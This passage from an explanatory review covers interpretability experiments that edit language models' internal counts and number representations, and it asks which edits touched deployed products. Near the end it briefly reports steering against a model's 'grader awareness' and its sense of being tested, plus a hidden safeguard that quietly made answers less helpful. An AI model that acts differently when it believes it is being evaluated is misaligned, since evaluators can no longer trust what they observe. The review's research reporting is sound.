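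- In gpt-oss-120b, the replacement started at layer 5 and worked exactly in 7 of 18 cases.

The controls make these modest success rates more convincing. Writing a sequence's own activations back into it changed none of the 13 answers in gpt-oss-20b. Transplanting activations from a sequence with the same count but different token positions changed none of the 8 answers, though some would probably have changed if the transplant carried only position. When the activations came from an earlier part of the donor sequence, the model continued from the count at that earlier point.

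Without such controls, a transplant can be impossible to interpret. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) describes a similar experiment on text-to-speech models. Activations from an unrelated item changed the number of spoken repetitions 1.34 times as much as activations from an item with a different count, so the transplant was too disruptive to test how the models count.

Transplanted activations can carry more than a count. Dai and Fan used the same method in Gemma on short histories in which objects swap places. The transplant moved the model's answers towards the donor's arrangement in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the task version, compared with 13% to 39% when they wrote back the model's own activations. The model could still correctly report what the text said about the swap that differed. When allowed to reason first, it went through the history again and gave the right location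 in 38 of 39 cases.

### Losing one's place in a written list

The same kind of transplant also affects models that count by writing a list. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B to count ten records about cities, scattered through a passage of about 10,000 tokens. The models listed the records without numbering them.

The team then replaced the activations for one listed item with those for the next. For example, after the model had listed the third record, the team gave it the activations for the fourth. Qwen skipped the fourth record and continued with the fifth in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21. When the team put back each item's own activations, Qwen skipped a record in 0 trials and Gemma in 2.

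Shan and colleagues point out that these activations also contain the name of the record. A model could therefore find its place by looking up what follows that record in the passage, without using a count.

### One number from text and from an image

The answer to an arithmetic problem is easier to isolate than a running count. Juan and colleagues studied whether Gemma 4 12B represents an answer such as 52 in the same way when it comes from 17 + 35 in a text prompt and from 91 − 39 in a picture.

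They tested addition and subtraction in both formats, using numbers and results from 0 to 99. For each of the four conditions, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a separate 22-dimensional subspace at the last token after layer 43 of 48. They chose 22 dimensions because it was the smallest size tested that kept at least 90% of the effect of 32 dimensions in every condition.

The score counts a swap between two problems as a success only if the model then writes the other problem's whole answer. Success rates averaged 83.1% for addition and 86.2% for subtraction in text, and 74.7% for addition and 69.3% for subtraction in images.

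Next, the team used the subspace trained on one condition to swap answers in another. They rescaled the results so that 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the subspace trained on the condition being tested.

| What differs between the conditions | Same subspace reused | With a fitted rotation and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Format | 53.2% | 91.4% |
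| Both | about 38% | 80.7% |

A subspace learned on addition works fairly well for subtraction in the same format, but transfer between text and images is much weaker. Subspaces learned on images work better on text (57.7%) than subspaces learned on text do on images (33.4%).

The fitted version doesn't reuse the old directions. It takes a change between two answers in one condition, such as from 52 to 71, and converts it into the other condition's subspace:

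Δz_image = αQ Δz_text

Here Δz is the change in the 22 coordinates, Q is a rotation (which may include a reflection) and α is a single scale factor. The same Q and α have to work for every pair of numbers, including in problems that weren't used to fit them. From text to images, α was about 0.65, so the same numerical change is a smaller step in the image condition. The rotation alone achieved 71.8% between formats, and the scale alone less than 1%. The model evidently arranges numbers in a similar pattern in both formats, but along different directions.

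The earlier finding that part of this subspace controls the next digit also holds when both digits differ. For example, combining the part that controls the current digit from 52 with the remaining part from 67 should make the model write 57. Across such pairs, the model wrote the expected number in 51.6% of cases, compared with 74.5% when both parts came from the same number.

The pattern also appeared in a second model, Ministral 3 14B, but swapping its 32-dimensional subspaces produced the whole intended number only 30% to 40% of the time.

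### Is there a curve?

Neither of the two main studies shows that the model depends on a curve. When Dai and Fan shifted the count, they moved each item from one measured activation to another, so the edit followed whatever path those activations form. But they didn't compare this path with a straight one or test points between counts. The transplants replaced whole activations and provide even less evidence about shape.

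Shan and colleagues found a curve in the passage when the models answered without listing the records. Three dimensions accounted for about 98% of the variance among the averages for successive records. Steering in a straight line at the last record didn't reliably move the answer up or down, but the team didn't test steering along the curve.

The arithmetic study came closest to testing a curve. Juan and colleagues looked for a single rotation that would map the average for any number to the average for the next. A circle with period 10 would allow this, because turning it by 36° always adds one. After aligning the four subspaces, they fitted the rotation to text addition only. For numbers left out of the fit, the rotated average was nearest to the correct next number in 65% to 70% of cases in every condition.

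However, when the team applied this rotation inside the model, it wrote the next number in only 9.5% of cases. The averages are arranged regularly, but moving along that arrangement barely controls the answer. This fits the earlier result that Fourier directions account for little of the causal effect in Gemma 4 12B. The swaps establish that a subspace controls the answer, whatever the shape of the points inside it.

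### Reading the weaker effects

The effect was not consistently weaker in larger models, so these numbers are weak evidence that larger models rely less on such representations. Gemma 4 26B responded to the shifted count at least as strongly as gpt-oss-20b, while Muse Glimmer 30B hardly responded. The two gpt-oss models make the closest comparison, but 10 of 13 and 7 of 18 are small samples. If both models had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. Dai and Fan also ran the larger model with its parameters stored at lower precision.

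The edit may have had no effect in Llama 3.3 70B because it was made too late in the model. It was tested at four of the 80 layers, starting at layer 19. In Llama 3.1 70B, Dunefsky and colleagues could change the target length of a sentence only up to about layer 18, because attention heads had already read it by then. The tasks differ, but attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B could also have read the running count before the edit.

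The results also depend on how edits are scored. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a logit measure, which can show an effect even when the model's answer stays the same, while Juan and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the whole answer was correct. If an edit produced each of two digits correctly 60% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would produce the whole number correctly only 36% of the time.

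In gpt-oss-120b, editing the running count moved the answer by 0.20 per item of shift (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28), while random edits didn't move it. This effect is weak, but it is still evidence that the model uses something in the edited subspace. The model may also recount the items in later layers or use information that the edit left unchanged.

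## Which interventions were made on deployed production models

Anyone can build a product on gpt-oss or Gemma 4, but Dai and Fan edited their own copies of these models, so no customer of such a product saw a shifted count. Anthropic was selling Claude 3.5 Haiku when its researchers published their edits to the model's character count. The phrase "in a deployed model" could describe either experiment, as well as an edit made to a model while the public was using it.

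### Three meanings of "in a deployed model"

In a developer experiment, a company edits the activations of a model it sells. This shows that a mechanism exists in a model people use, but usually only the company can repeat the experiment.

In an open-weight experiment, researchers edit a model whose parameters are public, so anyone can repeat the test. Other companies may run the same model as a product, but their version may differ from the one in the experiment, for instance because they have trained it further.

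In a served change, the company alters the activations in the running service, so users receive the altered model's answers.

In all three cases, the model is only part of the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same parameters and different safeguards. An experiment on those parameters applies to both products, but it doesn't show what customers of either one would see.

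The table sorts the main cases. The last column says whether the edit changed a number or a position.

| Sense | Model | What the edit changed | Number or position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer experiment | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Character count and characters remaining | Yes |
| Developer experiment | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for addition | Yes |
| Developer experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotion concepts | No |
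| Developer experiment | Claude Mythos 5 | Awareness of being graded | No |
| Open-weight experiment | Llama 3.1 8B | Numbers in sums, months, ages, character count | Yes |
| Open-weight experiment | Llama 3.3 70B | Running count, with hardly any effect | Yes |
| Open-weight experiment | gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Running count | Yes |
| Served change | Claude 3 Sonnet | One feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge | No |
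| Served change | Llama 3.3 70B | Features chosen by the user | Up to the user |
| Served change | Claude Fable 5 | Help with AI development, possibly by steering | No |

The interpretability company Goodfire ran at least two of the open-weight models in a commercial service that included tools for editing them. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* names the two models whose features the service used. But researchers used their own copies of these models for the experiments on numbers.

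### When Claude 3.5 Haiku was on sale

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) called it the company's "lightweight production model". The linebreaking study appeared on 21 October 2025.

According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025, meaning that the model still worked but the company no longer recommended it. Anthropic retired the model on 19 February 2026. The study came out 59 days before the deprecation and four months before the retirement. Under Anthropic's October 2025 definitions, deprecation closed a model to new customers, so Claude 3.5 Haiku was presumably still open to them when the study appeared. The model was deprecated but still running when Gurnee and colleagues posted an archival version of the study in January 2026.

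These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service have their own dates, so some customers may have kept access for longer. On Anthropic's platforms, the model was deployed in production when the study came out, but it no longer is.

### Where the edits ran

Gurnee and colleagues name the model and the feature dictionary, a crosscoder with 10 million features. They don't specify which early layers they edited or what system the edited model ran on. Lindsey's team says it intervened "in the original model", meaning Claude rather than the simplified stand-in the team used to form its hypotheses.

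The edits almost certainly ran on a research copy, because editing the live service would have changed customers' answers. It is unclear whether that copy matched the served version in every detail, such as numerical precision. Such small differences probably would not matter for a representation that accounts for line breaks across many widths.

### What outsiders could check

The "@@" illusion needs only a prompt, so any customer could have tried it before the model's retirement. A customer who sees only text can estimate a probability by running the prompt many times. With 100 runs of the aluminum prompt, an estimate of 0.79 for the line break has a standard error of about 0.04. If the marker lowered the true probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), the difference between 100 runs with the marker and 100 without it would be more than four times the standard error of that difference.

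Customers could also have repeated the basic performance test, in which Gurnee and colleagues measured line breaks in 200 prose passages at widths from 20 to 140 characters. Such tests check the behaviour but can't show which attention heads produce it.

Requests for Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's own platforms have failed since the model was retired, so outsiders can no longer run even the prompt tests there. They can try the illusion on a newer Claude model, but a failure to reproduce it would be weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

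Researchers need to look inside a model to learn how it works, because its own explanation may be wrong. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the features active while it produced the answer suggested a different method.

Outsiders have to use other models to check activations. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs of a line-break prompt for two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. T-Tech looked for the curve in several model families, and Todd and colleagues deleted it in Llama 3.1 8B. These studies can show that the mechanism is common but can't confirm the numbers from Claude.

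Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the models' parameters for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. If access is through text alone, researchers will be able to repeat only the prompt tests. Repeating the count substitution would require the parameters or a service that lets users edit activations.

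### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers intervened on the features this model uses for addition seven months before they changed its representation of the character count. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and Lindsey's companion paper report these earlier interventions.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that approximates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the approximated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is about 22%, so it misses a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

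To learn what the features respond to, the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. The features fall into three main kinds.

| Kind of feature | Examples for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Add features, for one of the numbers | "ends in 9", "near 57" |
| Lookup-table features, for a combination of both | "one ends in 6 and the other in 9", "near 36 plus near 60" |
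| Sum features, for the result | "ends in 5", "near 92", "ends in 95" |

One path through these features works out the last digit, while others estimate the size of the answer. The last digit limits the answer to 5, 15, 25 and so on, and the rough estimate is near 92, so the closest candidate is 95. The estimate can be a few units off without causing a mistake. But if it fell to 89, the closest candidate would be 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. GPT-J's most common errors were of this size.

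Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs lookup-table features as an intermediate step. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so for a + b it has the form

p(a, b) = g(a) + k(b) + c

where g and k can be any functions and c is a constant. It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature is active when its input is high enough (above zero, if c includes the threshold). If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is too, and the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but a later feature can by combining several lookup-table features. The neurons in Llama's MLPs are less restricted, because each multiplies two weighted sums.

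### Changing the digits

To test this account, the team edited groups of features in Claude. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value and kept the attention patterns from the unedited run.

| Features reversed | Effect on 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", for the first number | The model answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9", for the second number | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size estimate weakens and the last-digit path hardly changes |
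| "One ends in 6 and the other in 9" | The probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
| "Ends in 95" | The probability spreads over a wider range |

The separation between the two paths is the most convincing result here. Editing the last digit left the size features mostly intact, and editing the size did not change the last-digit features.

The particular wrong answers are harder to interpret. Reversing a feature removes a value without supplying another, so there is no clear prediction for what the model should write instead. Adding 9 to 9 in the ones place would explain the answer of 98, but the same reasoning gives 92 for the second edit, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

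Lindsey and colleagues made a cleaner edit by replacing one lookup-table feature with another. They had noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in many texts that aren't written as sums. In an astronomical table, for example, it was active where a measurement began at minute 6 and should end about 39 minutes later, at minute 45.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicted that year. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the expected last digit because 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature for plain sums and for calculations it has to recognise from context.

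However, both edits come from single examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes. In the same study, they injected a planned rhyme word into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. Testing the digit edits on a similar sample of sums would show how reliably they work.

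### A table of features or a set of circles?

The two papers describe the addition mechanism as a table of separate features. The edits reversed or replaced entries in that table, and none moved an activation along a fitted curve.

But a sparse dictionary could also produce such a table from a curve, as it did for the character count. Features for the ten possible last digits could cover a circle of period 10 in the same way.

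Ameisen and colleagues compare their results with the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. They see the features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the same method, and some of them resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with waves. Other important features fit the helix less well. Some respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and have no simple description in terms of waves. Ameisen and colleagues also accept that their dictionary may not divide the computation in the simplest way.

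Researchers changed numbers inside a commercially available model by swapping one digit's feature for another's. These edits don't show whether the numbers lie on a curve, because a swap could also be a move between two points on a circle. A better test would average the model's activations for each number, fit circles to the averages and rotate the circle with period 10 by 36°. If the model adds on that circle, the last digit of every answer should go up by one.

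### Steering in newer products

Anthropic later made similar interventions on models it sells, but to study other subjects. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotion concepts changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic still offered that model when the study appeared in April 2026, and retired it on 30 November.

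The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Its table of contents includes steering against "grader awareness" (the model's internal representation that something is scoring its work) and suppressing the model's representation that it is being tested. None of the headings refers to an intervention on representations of number or position.

The OpenAI and Google models used in the 2026 experiments on running counts were gpt-oss and Gemma 4, open-weight models that are separate from those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The results can't be assumed to hold for those products, especially since the same count edit had quite different effects in the six models that Dai and Fan tested.

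### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with altered activations on its website. Its researchers had found a feature that is active when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it, and they increased that feature's activation.

According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the company changed only the model's internal activations, without adding hidden instructions to the prompt or training the model further. The altered model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports that its first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

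An advantage of the demonstration over the laboratory studies was that users could try any prompt, including ones the researchers would never have chosen. But it produced examples rather than measurements. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the early steering experiments as qualitative and follows them with a closer study of social bias.

Editing a position or a number differs from turning up a feature. Turning up a feature adds more of one direction whatever the activation held before, with no particular target value, and it succeeds if the model talks more about the bridge. The count substitution in Claude 3.5 Haiku works only if the researchers know that the current count is 42, and changing it to 30 should have the specific effect of making "aluminum" fit on the line.

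Serving a false count to the public would therefore take more work. To make the model count 12 characters too few, for example, the service would have to calculate the true count c at every token and replace its average activation with the one for c − 12:

h_new = h − μ_c + μ_(c−12)

In text with 50-character lines, the model should then write lines of about 62 characters. Those longer lines might also raise its estimate of the line width, making the next ones longer still. Golden Gate Claude didn't require keeping track of such effects, and researchers couldn't use it to test whether a model responds correctly to one value instead of another.

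### Steering as a service and as a safeguard

Later services let users make the edits themselves. In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted service for mechanistic interpretability. Customers could find features in Llama 3.3 70B and change their strength. Goodfire had withdrawn the service by February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, also offered steering for the same model, according to its *Fall update*.

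A user of such a service could turn up a feature related to numbers. But as in Golden Gate Claude, this would only change the strength of one feature, not set a count to a chosen value. Users also knew the model had been altered.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced in the system card a safeguard that would make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, lists changing the prompt, steering vectors, and training a small set of additional parameters as possible methods. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that users would not see when it was active.

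After protests from researchers, Anthropic announced within two days that it would make the safeguard visible. It would now send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time. In statements collected by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, and it called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

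We can't tell from the quoted passage which of the three methods applied to which requests, or whether a steering vector ever altered a customer's answer. If one did, its purpose was to make the model less helpful on one subject, not to change a number or position. Hidden edits would still matter to anyone who tests a model only through prompts, because an odd answer could come from the edit instead of the model. This intervention probably wouldn't have affected a test about line breaks, because it targeted work such as training systems and chip design.
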